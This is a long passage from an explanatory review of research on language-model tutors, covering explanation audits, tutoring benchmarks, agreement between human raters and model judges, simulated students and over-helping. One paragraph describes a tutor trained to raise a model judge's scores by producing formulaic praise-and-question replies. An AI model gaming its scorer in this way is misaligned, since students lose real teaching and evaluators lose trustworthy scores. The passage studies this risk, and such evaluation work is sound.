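Faithfulness is harder to check when a language model produces the score as well as the explanation, because there is no separate breakdown to compare the explanation with. Researchers can delete the sentences that the explanation cites and see whether the score changes. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) applied this test to about 6,000 transcript segments from school lessons, which models had scored for the quality of the teacher's feedback. Deleting the sentences that SHAP identified usually changed the scores more than deleting the ones that language models gave as their reasons. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out problems with deletion tests. A language model's output can change because of a missing comma, or stay the same because the model relies on general knowledge when the relevant text is gone.

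### A four-layer audit

Pan, Meng and Suk (2026) report a more complete check in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*. They wanted a single small model that could read a student's profile, estimate how much an advanced mathematics course would raise the student's chance of enrolling in a four-year college, explain the estimate and recommend whether to take the course. Such a model can run on a laptop, so student records need not go to an outside company, which simplifies data protection.

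A conventional statistical model first estimated the benefit for each student, and each estimate was then split into an average, several contributions and a remainder. For one student, the average benefit was 0.2289, or about 23 percentage points. Attending a private school lowered the estimate by 0.0463 and strong mathematics scores lowered it by 0.0409, while a below-average family background raised it by 0.0382. The other terms and a remainder of 0.0201 brought the total to 0.2150. A large language model turned these breakdowns into prose. The small model, a version of Google's Gemma 4 with about two billion active parameters, was trained on roughly 7,000 of these texts.

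The design limits what the writer can make up. To interpret a number, the writer has to use a stock phrase derived from the statistical model, such as "lower socioeconomic status is associated with larger benefits". The breakdown lists the remainder as unexplained, so the writer doesn't need to find a reason for it.

The audit has four layers:

1. The arithmetic adds up, every cited factor appears with its value and contribution, and every number in the text comes from the breakdown.
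2. The cited factors are ones that really influence the estimate.
3. The recommendation matches the right decision, or the statistical model's decision when nobody knows the right one.
4. The text does not recommend the course to students it would harm.

The faithful account of the predicted mark of 62 would pass the first layer, because 70 − 6 − 4 + 2 equals 62. It would also pass if the predictive model had been wrong to lower the mark for missed quizzes.

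The last two layers require knowing which students the course benefits and which it harms. In real data, nobody can observe the same student both with and without the course, so Pan and colleagues also built simulated data in which they set every student's true benefit. They made two versions, in which 97.1% and 72.5% of students truly benefited. They trained the small model on either the true benefits or a statistical model's estimates of them.

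| Students who truly benefit | The small model learned from | Texts with all numbers grounded | Cited factors that were irrelevant | Harmed students wrongly told to go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.1% | True benefits | 99.8% | 0% | 28.9% |
| 97.1% | Estimates | 99.8% | 26.3% | 100% |
| 72.5% | True benefits | 99.8% | 0% | 2.8% |
| 72.5% | Estimates | 99.8% | 26.3% | 36.5% |

The share of texts with grounded numbers is the same in every row, although the advice ranges from mostly safe to harmful for every student at risk. Checking the numbers in an explanation therefore does not show whether the advice is safe. The overall accuracy of the decisions does not show this either, because 97.1% of all recommendations were still correct when every student at risk got the wrong advice. A rule that recommends the course to everyone gets the same score.

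Most of that failure came from the statistical model, which had already recommended the treatment to 92.6% of the students the treatment would harm. The small model then learned to recommend it to the rest. But even when trained on the true benefits, the small model gave the wrong advice to 28.9% of harmed students in the version where such students were rare, probably because its training data had so few examples of them.

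The same thing happened with real data. Pan and colleagues used a national survey of 9,167 American high school students and held back 1,834 of them for testing. For these students, 98.8% of the small model's explanations passed the text checks, and the rest had minor slips, such as a direction word that contradicted a small contribution. The small model's main reason matched the statistical model's for 81% of students. The statistical model recommended against the course for 34 students, but the small model recommended it to all 34. Nobody knows whether the course would have harmed them, because the original estimates are uncertain. However, a counsellor who relied on the small model would not have known that the recommendation was in doubt.

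Even a perfect audit score would not show that the cited factors are causes. As Pan and colleagues note, the breakdown describes associations within the fitted model. Estimating the effect of the course requires further assumptions, including that the survey recorded everything that influenced both course choice and college enrolment.

### Whether the prediction fits the student

Some tutoring systems use a language model instead of a statistical model to estimate what a student knows. Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, using records from ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform for schools. Each model received a student's earlier answers and predicted whether the next one would be correct. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct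 than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

Llama 3 8B, a small language model, scored 0.69 before training on the platform's data and 0.77 after. A deep knowledge tracing model, a much smaller network built for the task, scored 0.83. The language model also made more errors early in a student's record, when a tutor has the least information, and sometimes lowered its estimate of a skill after a correct answer. Llama 3 8B dates from 2024, so newer models may do better. Until someone tests them, it is safer to use a purpose-built model for the prediction and the language model to explain it.

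### Why ratings do not measure faithfulness

Asking teachers which explanation they prefer is much easier than auditing one. In *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard* (Deriyeva and Paassen, 2025), 12 people with university teaching experience rated a dashboard that displays estimates of a student's skills. Each participant saw three versions in random order: the dashboard alone, the dashboard with explanations by teachers, and the dashboard with explanations by the language model Qwen 32B. Each version showed two simulated students.

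Participants rated the system's performance higher with the model's explanations than with the teachers' (d = 0.96 standard deviations). They also preferred the model's descriptions of students' skills (d = 1.34) and its recommendations (d = 0.95). They rated their understanding of the system's purpose about the same with both.

Deriyeva and Paassen acknowledge that the sample was small and homogeneous and that the teachers' explanations had flaws. They also describe the model's explanations as more extensive and detailed, so participants may simply have preferred longer texts. No students took part, so the ratings are not evidence of learning.

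The larger problem is that people who rate an explanation mostly judge its plausibility, or how convincing it sounds. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found language models' explanations persuasive even when the underlying prediction was wrong. For the predicted 62, a teacher might well prefer the explanation based on lost motivation, because it reads like something a perceptive tutor would write. Only someone who checked it against the breakdown would find that the platform has no data on motivation.

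An example from lending shows that a fluent explanation can get the reasons for a prediction wrong. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), Pratama and Tseng examined an explanation of why a borrower was high-risk. It put the borrower in the right risk band, and they judged that it would pass casual review, but three of the four factors it cited had lowered the estimated risk. Ratings can show whether teachers would welcome a dashboard's explanations, but faithfulness has to be measured against the data.

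### Whether replies change when the data change

A tutor may receive a student's whole record and still give the reply it would give any other student. In Adak and colleagues' survey, only 20 of the 88 studies had a tutor that explicitly estimated what the learner knew, felt or wanted, and 14 of those used the estimate to choose what to do next. Even in those 14, the estimate might make little difference to the reply. The direct test is to change the student's data and check whether the reply changes.

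*Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (Borchers and Shou, 2025) uses 75 moments from sessions in which children solved equations on a computer tutor while a parent helped. For each moment, a prompt asked a language model to suggest messages for the parent to send. The prompt contained the equation, the child's correct steps, the child's incorrect steps, the tutor's hints, the tutor's suggested next step and the skills involved. The researchers removed one part at a time but always kept the equation. Including the original, this made six versions of each prompt, and three models produced 1,350 replies in total.

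The researchers converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how far apart the lists were. They used this to test whether removing a part of the prompt changed the replies more than chance would. Only one of the 15 combinations of model and missing part produced a significant change. Llama3-70B's replies differed when the child's errors were removed (p = 0.035), but GPT-4o's did not change significantly (p = 0.293). Removing the skill data did not significantly change any model's replies. One result below 0.05 in 15 tests is about what chance alone would produce, so the evidence for Llama3-70B is weak.

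Some of the suggestions were generic. When a child was stuck on 4x − 2 = 6, Llama3-8B proposed "Tell me what you think you should do next to solve for x," which would suit almost any equation. GPT-4o's suggestion at least mentioned cancelling constants.

But the experiment does not prove that the models ignored the data. A model can often infer the skill from the equation, so removing the skill's name removes little information. The test was also strict, because it measured chance by pairing all the replies at random, and most of those pairs contained replies to different moments. Removing a part therefore counted as significant only if it changed the reply more than switching to a different moment typically would. The data came from only ten families using one algebra tutor, and all three models are now old.

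Newer studies address related questions without repeating the experiment. *MUSE* (2026) uses programming problems with several valid solutions and measures how often a tutor supports the one the student has in mind. An unmodified Gemma model did so 51% of the time when the student's idea was correct and 42% when it was wrong. Extra training on suitable examples raised these figures to 61% and 60%. Three of the models tested were 12 to 20 percentage points more likely to support a correct idea if the tutor asked about the student's approach before introducing its own.

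The LongTutor benchmark gives the tutor a history of 199 records per learner. According to *RegulaTutor* (2026), it tests separately whether the tutor finds the relevant records, diagnoses the difficulty and teaches accordingly. This helps to locate a failure, because a generic reply could result from a problem at any of these stages. *RegulaTutor* uses LongTutor's 1,000 annotated cases to test newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

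A school can run its own small test of how a platform explains predicted marks. Staff take a few dozen invented records, change one fact in each, such as three missed quizzes to none, and have the platform recalculate the prediction. In that example, the new explanation should no longer mention missed quizzes or advise the student to catch up on them. As in the audits for bias, staff should also generate several explanations from each unchanged record for comparison.

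## Teaching quality and how it is scored

Teaching quality, the second of the five evidence levels, is how well a reply follows principles of good teaching, as judged by a rubric. A reply can be true and match the student's record but still be poor teaching. For example, if a student expands 2(x − 3) = 10 as 2x − 3 = 10, the reply "x = 8" is accurate but doesn't show the student how to expand the brackets.

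### Solving a problem and teaching it

Teaching a student to solve the equation requires more of a model than finding the answer, 8. The model has to infer what the student believes about brackets, choose how much to explain, and leave some of the work to the student.

*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on solving school word problems and on replying to students who had made a mistake. A scoring program then compared each reply with one that a human teacher had written to the same student.

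| Model | Problems solved | Replies that scored above the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, specialized in mathematics | 88% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, small and general | 60% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 50% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro, specialized in tutoring | 94% | 64% |

The results from Macina and colleagues support the claim that being good at solving problems does not make a model good at teaching. The researchers go further and describe a trade-off between the two, but LearnLM did well at both. Instructions also matter, since GPT-4o's rate rose from 50% to 82% when it was prompted to nudge students, ask guiding questions and avoid overloading them.

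Part of the gap comes from the scoring. The program learned from examples in which a reply containing part of the solution counted as worse. A mathematics model that gives every student a full solution will therefore lose nearly every comparison, however clear the solution is.

### Two replies to one mistake

Researchers have to define what a good reply contains before they can score teaching. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) combines the criteria of four earlier studies into eight dimensions for judging replies to a student's mistake or confusion in mathematics. A rater picks one of three labels on each dimension, usually "yes", "to some extent" or "no".

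Here are two invented replies to the student who wrote 2x − 3 = 10 and got x = 6.5.

- Reply A: "That isn't right. The 2 multiplies the 3 as well, so line 1 should be 2x − 6 = 10, and x = 8."
- Reply B: "Nice work on lines 2 and 3, which follow from line 1. Line 1 has a slip, though. What does the 2 outside the bracket multiply? Try writing that line again."

| Dimension | Question for the rater | Desired label | Reply A | Reply B |
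|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | Does the tutor recognize that there is a mistake? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistake location | Does the reply point to the real mistake? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revealing the answer | Does the reply give the final answer? | No | Yes | No |
| Providing guidance | Does it offer a correct and relevant hint, explanation or example? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Actionability | Is it clear what the student should do next? | Yes | No | Yes |
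| Coherence | Does it fit what the student said? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tone | Is it encouraging, neutral or offensive? | Encouraging | Neutral | Encouraging |
| Human-likeness | Does it sound natural? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Reply B gets the desired label on all eight dimensions, and reply A gets it on five. Reply A identifies and explains the mistake as well as reply B does, but leaves the student nothing to work out.

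Raters have to judge each dimension separately because a reply can succeed on one and fail on a closely related one. Maurya and colleagues describe a tutor who writes only "24 × 10 = ?", which tells the student what to do but offers no guidance.

The middle label, "to some extent", covers very different faults. In one training example for raters, 3 kg of apples cost $6, and the tutor tells the student they cost $18. The guidelines give this guidance the same label that a correct but incomplete hint would get.

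The scheme also assumes that a tutor should hold back the answer. Maurya and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the conversations they used are mostly short and stop at a mistake early in the solution. But a student who has never learned to expand a bracket cannot answer the question in reply B, and one who has already failed after three hints may need the explanation in reply A. The scheme has no dimension for what the student already knows or has tried.

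### How the main benchmarks work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method that researchers use to compare models. Maurya and colleagues built one, MRBench, around their eight dimensions. It has 192 conversations that end in a student's mistake or confusion. Seven models each wrote a one-sentence reply to every conversation. The benchmark also includes 192 replies from expert human tutors and 60 from novices. Four trained annotators labelled all 1,596 replies.

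GPT-4 recognized the mistake in 94% of its replies, but it revealed the answer in 47% and made the next step clear in only 46%. Llama 3.1 405B recognized just as many mistakes, revealed the answer less than half as often, and made the next step clear in 74% of its replies.

Llama also scored higher than the expert human tutors on mistake identification (94% to 76%), location (84% to 63%) and guidance (77% to 67%). The annotators judged 96% of replies by Anthropic's Sonnet natural, compared with 88% of the experts' replies. These models may respond better to mistakes, but MRBench cannot establish this because no student read the replies. Llama's replies were also longer, averaging 229 characters to the experts' 85, which gave them more room to name a mistake, locate it and explain it.

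Every new model would need a new round of human labelling. Macina and colleagues avoided this cost by training a small language model to do the scoring. It learned from pairs of replies to the same student, one of them marked as better. It gives each reply a number, and the difference between two numbers translates into a probability:

chance that B is better than A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of B − score of A))

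If reply B scores 2 and reply A scores 0, the predicted chance that B is the better reply is 0.88. Training adjusts the scoring model so that the reply marked as better usually gets the higher score. The researchers tested the model on 482 cases in which an expert had improved a novice tutor's reply. It ranked the expert's version higher in 84% of them.

In *TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025), subject experts wrote a separate list of criteria for each task, with 15,220 criteria in total. The 1,490 tasks cover six science, mathematics and computing subjects at high-school level, and 828 include an image, such as a photo of handwritten work. In each task, the model has to clear up a student's confusion about an explanation, assess a solution or give a hint. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, decides whether the reply meets each of the criteria for that task.

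The criteria carry weights. For a hint about the bracket mistake, an expert might write these four:

- The reply says that the error is in line 1 (+5).
- It asks a question that leads the student to the correction (+5).
- It acknowledges that the later steps are sound (+1).
- It reveals the final answer (−5).

A reply's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights, which is 11 here. Reply B scores 11 ÷ 11, or 100%. Reply A scores (5 − 5) ÷ 11, or 0%, because the penalty for revealing the answer cancels the credit for finding the error.

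In 2025 the best model on TutorBench was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 55.7%, and no leading model met 60% of the criteria for key tutoring skills. That no longer holds, as Muse Spark is now first on the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *TutorBench* page, with 68.6%. Other newer models improved little or not at all. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 56.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53.0%, less than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The leaderboard has no entries from the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 families.

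Srinivasa and colleagues kept a task only if at least three of five leading models scored below 50% on it. The benchmark therefore leaves out most tasks on which those models did well, so these percentages don't measure the share of everyday tutoring requests that a model handles well.

TutorBench can also give a tutor a lower score for teaching in small steps. ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI designed with teachers, scored 46.9%, while ordinary GPT-5 scored 55.3%. Srinivasa and colleagues attribute part of the difference to study mode's tendency to give a partial explanation, ask a question and wait for an answer. The benchmark scores a single reply, so anything the tutor leaves for the next turn counts as missing. Study mode also made real mistakes, and in one case approved a flawed solution.

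Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver to Tutor*, built KMP-Bench from mathematics conversations for children up to grade 8, with an average of 9.3 exchanges. They cut each conversation off before one of the tutor's turns and had a model write the next reply. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge to compare this reply with the original on four general criteria and on three more for each teaching principle that applied. The six principles are challenge, explanation, modelling, practice, questioning and feedback.

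DeepSeek-V3 won 73.1% of these comparisons and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 72.5%. Gemini 2.0 Flash won only 41.1%, although in a separate test it produced a correct solution 96.7% of the time after reviewing a student's work. The most common fault in the dialogues was poorly judged scaffolding, at 32.5% of errors. Another 25.8% were replies that offered something tangential instead of what the student needed. The benchmark is from 2026, but these models date from 2025 or earlier.

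*Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests teaching work as well as tutoring. Its benchmark, EduAgentBench, has 50 questions that call for a teacher's judgement, 40 tutoring conversations and 60 tasks on a simulated course platform. One task starts from 120 students' attempts at an economics exam. The model has to find the concepts students did worst on, revise a set of slides, write a follow-up quiz, notify an adviser and post an announcement without compromising students' privacy.

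Across 11 models, the pass rate was 89.6% on the judgement questions, 35.7% on the tutoring conversations and 32.7% on the platform jobs. Models can evidently choose the right teaching strategy when all the evidence is in the prompt, but they often fail to carry it out. In the economics job, GLM-5.1 wrote plausible teaching material but left the assigned slides unchanged. A platform job passes only if every essential part is right, so the average partial score on these jobs was much higher, at 0.70 out of 1.

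| Benchmark | Task | Scorer | Leading result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRBench | Write one sentence in reply to a mistake | Trained annotators | Llama 3.1 405B: correct, relevant guidance in 77% of replies |
| MathTutorBench | Reply to a mistake; solve and check problems | Trained scoring model | GPT-4o with teaching instructions: 82% of replies above the teacher's |
| TutorBench | Explain, assess or give a hint | Model judge with expert criteria | Muse Spark: 68.6% of weighted criteria |
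| KMP-Bench | Continue a long mathematics conversation | Model judge with a reference reply | DeepSeek-V3: 73.1% of comparisons won |
| EduAgentBench | Judge, tutor and run a course | Software checks and model judges | GLM-5.1: 63.8% average pass rate; 52.5% on tutoring |

The percentages measure different things, so 82% on one benchmark is not better than 53% on another. A single total can also hide an important weakness. *PEBBLE*, a benchmark of short tutoring conversations that penalizes over-helping, scores five aspects of teaching separately. The eight models it covers came close to full marks for emotional support and for helping students reflect on their thinking. They did much worse at asking questions to diagnose a problem and at correcting misconceptions, which are the skills that matter most for the student with the bracket mistake.

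### How far human raters agree

If two careful people cannot agree on whether a reply gives guidance, a model's score for guidance means little. But raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose two raters each answer "yes" for 80% of replies, without reading them. They will still agree on 68%, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Researchers therefore report kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

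kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If these raters agree on 90% of the replies, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In Maurya and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators reached an average kappa of 0.71 on 40 conversations. Six researchers who later used four of the dimensions reached 0.64 on 83 replies. Both figures conventionally count as substantial agreement, though the raters still disagreed on a fair number of replies.

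These raters were trained annotators and researchers who used a shared guide. Their agreement shows that people can learn to apply the scheme fairly consistently. Teachers without the training might agree less, and the scheme could still leave out something that good teachers notice.

The raters for TutorBench were closer to practising tutors, with degrees in their subjects and tutoring or professional experience. When 69 of them checked replies against the written criteria, their average agreement was 0.75. Experts often disagreed about whether a reply met a criterion, even though the criteria were narrow and pass-or-fail.

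### How well model judges match people

Human raters are slow and expensive, so most benchmarks use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's replies. Maurya and colleagues tested a judge called Prometheus 2 on MRBench by measuring the correlation between its scores and the human labels. A correlation of 1 means the two always rise and fall together, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means they tend to move in opposite directions.

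A year later, *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) reported on a public competition to build better scorers. More than 50 teams took part. They developed their systems on 2,476 labelled replies, then predicted the human labels for 1,547 new ones on four of the eight dimensions.

The main measure was macro F1. For each label, F1 combines precision (the share of replies given the label that deserve it) and recall (the share of replies deserving the label that were given it). Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "yes", "to some extent" and "no", so rare labels count as much as common ones. A program that always answers "yes" is right about mistake identification 73.6% of the time, but its macro F1 is only 28.3%, because its F1 is 84.8% for "yes" and zero for the other two labels.

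| Dimension | Prometheus 2: correlation with people, across seven tutors | Best competition system: macro F1 | Always choosing the most common label: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | −0.67 to 0.02 | 71.8% | 28.3% |
| Mistake location | −0.58 to 0.09 | 59.8% | 24.5% |
| Revealing the answer | −0.51 to −0.05 | Not included | Not included |
| Providing guidance | −0.51 to 0.04 | 58.3% | 23.1% |
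| Actionability | −0.46 to 0.02 | 70.9% | 22.0% |
| Coherence | −0.33 to 0.06 | Not included | Not included |
| Tone | −0.62 to −0.11 | Not included | Not included |
| Human-likeness | 0.03 to 0.11 | Not included | Not included |

Prometheus 2 was useless as a judge here. Its scores had strongly negative correlations with the human labels, which suggests that something besides poor judgement went wrong. Its instructions used 1 for "yes" and 3 for "no", so it may have reversed many scores by treating higher numbers as better. The problem could only be found by comparing its scores with the human labels.

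The competition systems did far better than a constant guess, but they were still unreliable on guidance and location. Scores are higher when "yes" and "to some extent" count as one label, reaching 78.6% for guidance. But that merged label also includes the tutor who gave the wrong price for the apples, so the easier test doesn't measure a difference that matters to students.

Every team misclassified the same four replies, three of which people had labelled "to some extent". The hardest conversation was about sharing 42 cookies, 63 sweets and 21 brownies among seven people so that each gets "the same number of each dessert". The student correctly worked out 6, 9 and 3, then objected that these numbers were not the same. The problem is badly worded, and a good tutor would say so. Most of the tutors gave unclear help, and most of the teams' predictions about the tutors' replies were wrong.

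The systems also misjudged 37% of expert human tutors' replies, compared with 20% of GPT-4's. An automatic scorer that works well on a chatbot's predictable style may therefore score good human teaching inaccurately.

In a separate part of the competition, teams had to identify which of nine tutors wrote each reply. The best system scored 97%. So removing a tutor's name doesn't make the scoring blind, because a judge may still respond to a recognizable style.

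LLM judges agree more closely with people when the questions are narrower. In Srinivasa and colleagues' TutorBench, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the experts was 0.78, slightly above the 0.75 between experts. Against the majority of three experts, its F1 was 0.82, while the best individual expert reached 0.91. The judge is therefore about as good as a typical expert, but not as good as the best one. A criterion such as "says that the error is in line 1" is easier to check than "provides guidance", so this result does not show that the same judge could score MRBench's broader dimensions.

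Shi and colleagues found that their judge matched human decisions in 89.8% of 300 sampled cases. This rate is less impressive than it looks because the tutors in the sample were strong. Human graders gave them the win in about 60% to 77% of comparisons, so a judge that always declared them the winner would have matched people at roughly those rates.

### Simulated students

Testing a tutor over a whole conversation requires a student. Children are hard to recruit, and no child can make the same mistake afresh with 11 different tutors, so researchers often use a language model to simulate the student. In Adak and colleagues' survey, 14 of the 88 studies did so.

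The simplest simulated student is a language model prompted to play a 12-year-old who forgets to multiply the second term in a bracket. More elaborate versions add a real student's past answers, or an estimate of ability that sets the chance of a correct response. MRBench also relies on simulation, since 132 of its 192 conversations come from a collection in which human tutors talked to a language model playing the student.

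A more detailed prompt does not guarantee that a simulated student will behave more realistically. Adak and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Martynova and others in which teachers found simulated students unrealistic in their attentiveness, language, emotions and consistency. In a 2026 comparison by Scarlatos and others, simulated students still differed from real ones in what they said, the errors they made and how they learned.

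An overly attentive student can make a weak tutor look as good as a strong one. Suppose one tutor gives clear hints, another gives vague ones, and each student gets up to three. If each hint works independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of three works is 1 − (1 − p)³.

| | Clear hints | Vague hints | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated student: chance that one hint works | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
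| Simulated student: solved after three hints | 99.9% | 99.2% | 0.7 points |
| Real student: chance that one hint works | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Real student: solved after three hints | 87.5% | 48.8% | 38.7 points |

Both tutors get almost full marks with the simulated student, but the vague tutor would leave half of a real class stuck. The simulated student reads every word, never gives up and, being a language model, may already know how to expand a bracket. Adak and colleagues call this last problem competence leakage. They also warn of fake confusion, in which a simulated student claims not to understand and then recovers unrealistically fast.

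Chen and colleagues try to reduce the leakage. Besides a simulated student, they use a weaker model as a test learner. It answers a question, reads the tutoring conversation and then answers a similar question. They sensibly count the result only if the weaker model got the first question wrong, since otherwise it had nothing to learn. But a model that improves after reading a worked solution may just be copying the method, so a tutor that explains everything could do well on this part of the score. That is presumably one reason the benchmark also checks for replies that give away the answer.

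The judge can also inflate a score. Suppose the tutor and the judge come from the same family of models, and both have learned to associate good teaching with warm praise and a closing question. The tutor answers every mistake with "Great effort! What do you think the 2 does?" and the judge gives it high marks each time. A teacher would see that the student has already failed to answer that question twice. If developers train the tutor to raise the judge's scores, it will produce more of these replies. Macina and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own scoring model.

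KMP-Bench has some of this overlap, because Shi and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash both to generate most of the material for the conversations and to judge the replies. Gemini's own score was only 41.1%, so it did not simply favour itself. In the human check, the judge gave LearnLM, which Google built on Gemini, 0.9 points more than people did, and gave Claude 2.6 points less. Both differences are in the direction expected if the judge favoured its own model family, but they are too small to establish that bias.

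TutorBench's judge is a Claude model, and Claude models did best at giving hints. But they trailed in the overall ranking, which is evidence against a general bias toward Claude models. To test for bias directly, researchers could have judges from several model families score the same replies, then compare each judge's scores with human ratings for tutors inside and outside its own family.

### From a high score to a good tutor

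A vendor that claims its assistant is a good tutor because it scored well on one of these benchmarks is relying on six premises.

1. **The tasks resemble what students ask.** This has partial support. TutorBench includes photographs of handwritten work, and much of the other material comes from real or realistic lessons. But most of the tasks are in mathematics or science, so the scores say little about essays, history or languages.

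2. **The rubric describes good teaching.** The criteria draw on research about how people learn, and in a small pilot four annotators found nothing missing from the eight dimensions. On the other hand, expert tutors scored below a language model on several of those dimensions, and study mode lost marks for waiting for an answer. Either result may reflect a flaw in the rubric.

3. **The scorer applies the rubric as a good teacher would.** The evidence is good for narrow, task-specific criteria and weak for broad ones such as guidance. It also applies only to the judge that the researchers tested, so a vendor that uses a different judge has to check it again.

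4. **Good single replies add up to a good conversation.** The available evidence is mostly unfavourable. In Macina and colleagues' tests, the share of Llama 3.1 70B's replies that beat the teacher's fell from 63% to 49% in longer conversations, though LearnLM's held steady. The low pass rate for tutoring on EduAgentBench points the same way.

5. **A tutor that works with simulated students also works with real ones.** Comparisons with real learners have found differences in exactly the behaviour that a tutor has to respond to. Chen and colleagues say themselves that their simulations cannot replace studies with students.

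6. **Students who get this kind of teaching learn more.** No benchmark described here gave people a later test. Some trials of individual tutors have measured learning, but a trial of one tutor cannot show that a higher benchmark score predicts more learning.

To test the last premise, researchers could randomly assign students to several tutors with clearly different scores, then give everyone the same exam without help. If students with higher-scoring tutors did better on the exam, schools could use the benchmark to choose between products. Until then, the individual ratings are more useful than the total. If a tutor often misses students' mistakes, a school has good reason to reject it, whatever its overall score.

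## Giving too much help

A tutor that has found a student's mistake still has to decide how much of the correction to supply. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the choice with a student who is solving 3x + 5 = 20 and asks whether x = 2. A good tutor would suggest putting 2 back into the equation, which gives 11 instead of 20. A worse one would write out the solution: 3x = 15, so x = 5. That reply is correct, but it leaves the student nothing to work out.

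Over-helping means giving an answer or doing a step that the student would have learned from doing. It differs from factual error because the solution may be correct. It also differs from cheating, which depends on the rules for the work and on what the student does with the reply. A student who copies a derivation from the assistant into graded homework may be cheating, while one who reads it during voluntary practice breaks no rule but still loses the practice.

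A tutor's reply can give too much help without containing the answer. If a student is solving 3x + 5 = 20 and the tutor writes 3x = 15, the student only has to divide by 3. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) counts a reply as leakage if it narrows the search so much that the student no longer works out the key step. For most students, the key step here is deciding to subtract 5, though for a beginner it could be the division.

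Language models often give students too much help. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) classifies about 14,600 replies to students working on assignments by how much help each reply gave. More than half contained a complete solution to the task, and another 40.3% contained a detailed explanation. Hints, prompts and minimal replies together made up less than 5%. After an explanation, 40.5% of students' next messages were conceptual questions, compared with 26.0% after a complete solution. The solutions may not have caused that difference, because students who want text written for them are likely to get it and then ask for more.

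### What SafeTutors measured

SafeTutors, a benchmark by Hazra and colleagues, covers 11 kinds of harm a tutor can do to learning, divided into 48 sub-risks.

| Kind of harm | Example of what the tutor does |
|---|---|
| Cognitive | Supplies the answer or the whole solution path |
| Epistemic | States a rule without explaining where it comes from |
| Metacognitive | Corrects an answer before the student has tried to check it |
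| Motivational | Removes the difficulty that makes a problem satisfying |
| Developmental and equity | Explains far above the student's level |
| Instructional alignment | Replaces the method the course teaches with a shortcut |
| Behavioural | Completes graded work for the student |
| Ethical | Produces text the student could hand in as their own |
| Informational | Gives a false scientific explanation |
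| Reflective | Presents one method as settled, with no alternatives |
| Pedagogical relationship | Encourages over-trust, dependence or emotional attachment |

The researchers used prompts to turn about 500 questions each in mathematics, physics and chemistry into requests that invite a particular harm. This produced 3,135 single exchanges and 2,820 dialogues of five to eight turns. They tested 11 models, and three other models voted on whether each reply or dialogue was harmful.

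Their best-known result is that pedagogical failures rose from 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% in dialogues. These figures cover only the last row of the table, the relationship between student and tutor, though they are easy to misread as a finding about giving answers away. Giving answers away belongs mainly in the first row, where the rate was already high in single exchanges and rose much less (in physics, from 73.6% to 85.9%). Averaged over all 11 kinds, harm rose by 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the subject.

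Even the jump to 77.8% does not require tutors to behave worse as a conversation goes on. The judges failed a whole dialogue if the harm occurred at any point in it. Suppose each reply independently has a 17.7% chance of failing. The chance of at least one failure is then:

- in five replies: 1 − 0.823⁵ ≈ 0.62
- in eight replies: 1 − 0.823⁸ ≈ 0.79

Replies in the same conversation are not really independent, but the calculation shows how much of the rise could come from counting.

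The dialogues also differed from the single exchanges in content. In each dialogue, the student began with a sincere question, then pushed harder and harder for the tutor to take over. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of length with the effect of pressure. Separating them would require long dialogues without pressure and single messages with pressure.

The judges' instructions also differed. For single exchanges, judges could rate any reply harmful if it asked no diagnostic question or went into needless detail. This may help explain why informational harm fell from 60.5% in single exchanges to 11.9% in dialogues, even though a longer conversation gives a tutor more chances to say something false. Hazra and colleagues attribute the fall to the extra context.

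The percentages don't estimate how often tutors fail in ordinary use, because GPT-5.2 filtered the requests and kept those it judged pedagogically unsafe. GPT-5.2 was also later one of the three judges. Human reviewers checked samples of the requests and verdicts and mostly agreed with them. Ten of the 11 models were open-weight, with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, and none was a leading model. The other model, GPT-5-mini, had relationship failures in 9% to 22% of single exchanges and 88% to 93% of dialogues, so the pattern is not confined to open-weight models.

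The same study separately measured how often models gave away the answer or a key step. Qwen2.5-72B did so in 37.9% of its single replies in chemistry, while the models with the lowest rates did so in 14% to 16%. These rates are far below the 70% or more for cognitive harm, which also covers replies that explain a method without asking the student to recall anything.

### Whether a correct answer can be unsafe

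Hazra and colleagues call the reply "No, x = 5" unsafe because a student who got a hundred replies like it might learn very little algebra, yet ordinary safety tests, which check for toxic or dangerous content, would always pass it. The student might not notice how little they are learning, because reading a clear solution can easily feel like understanding it.

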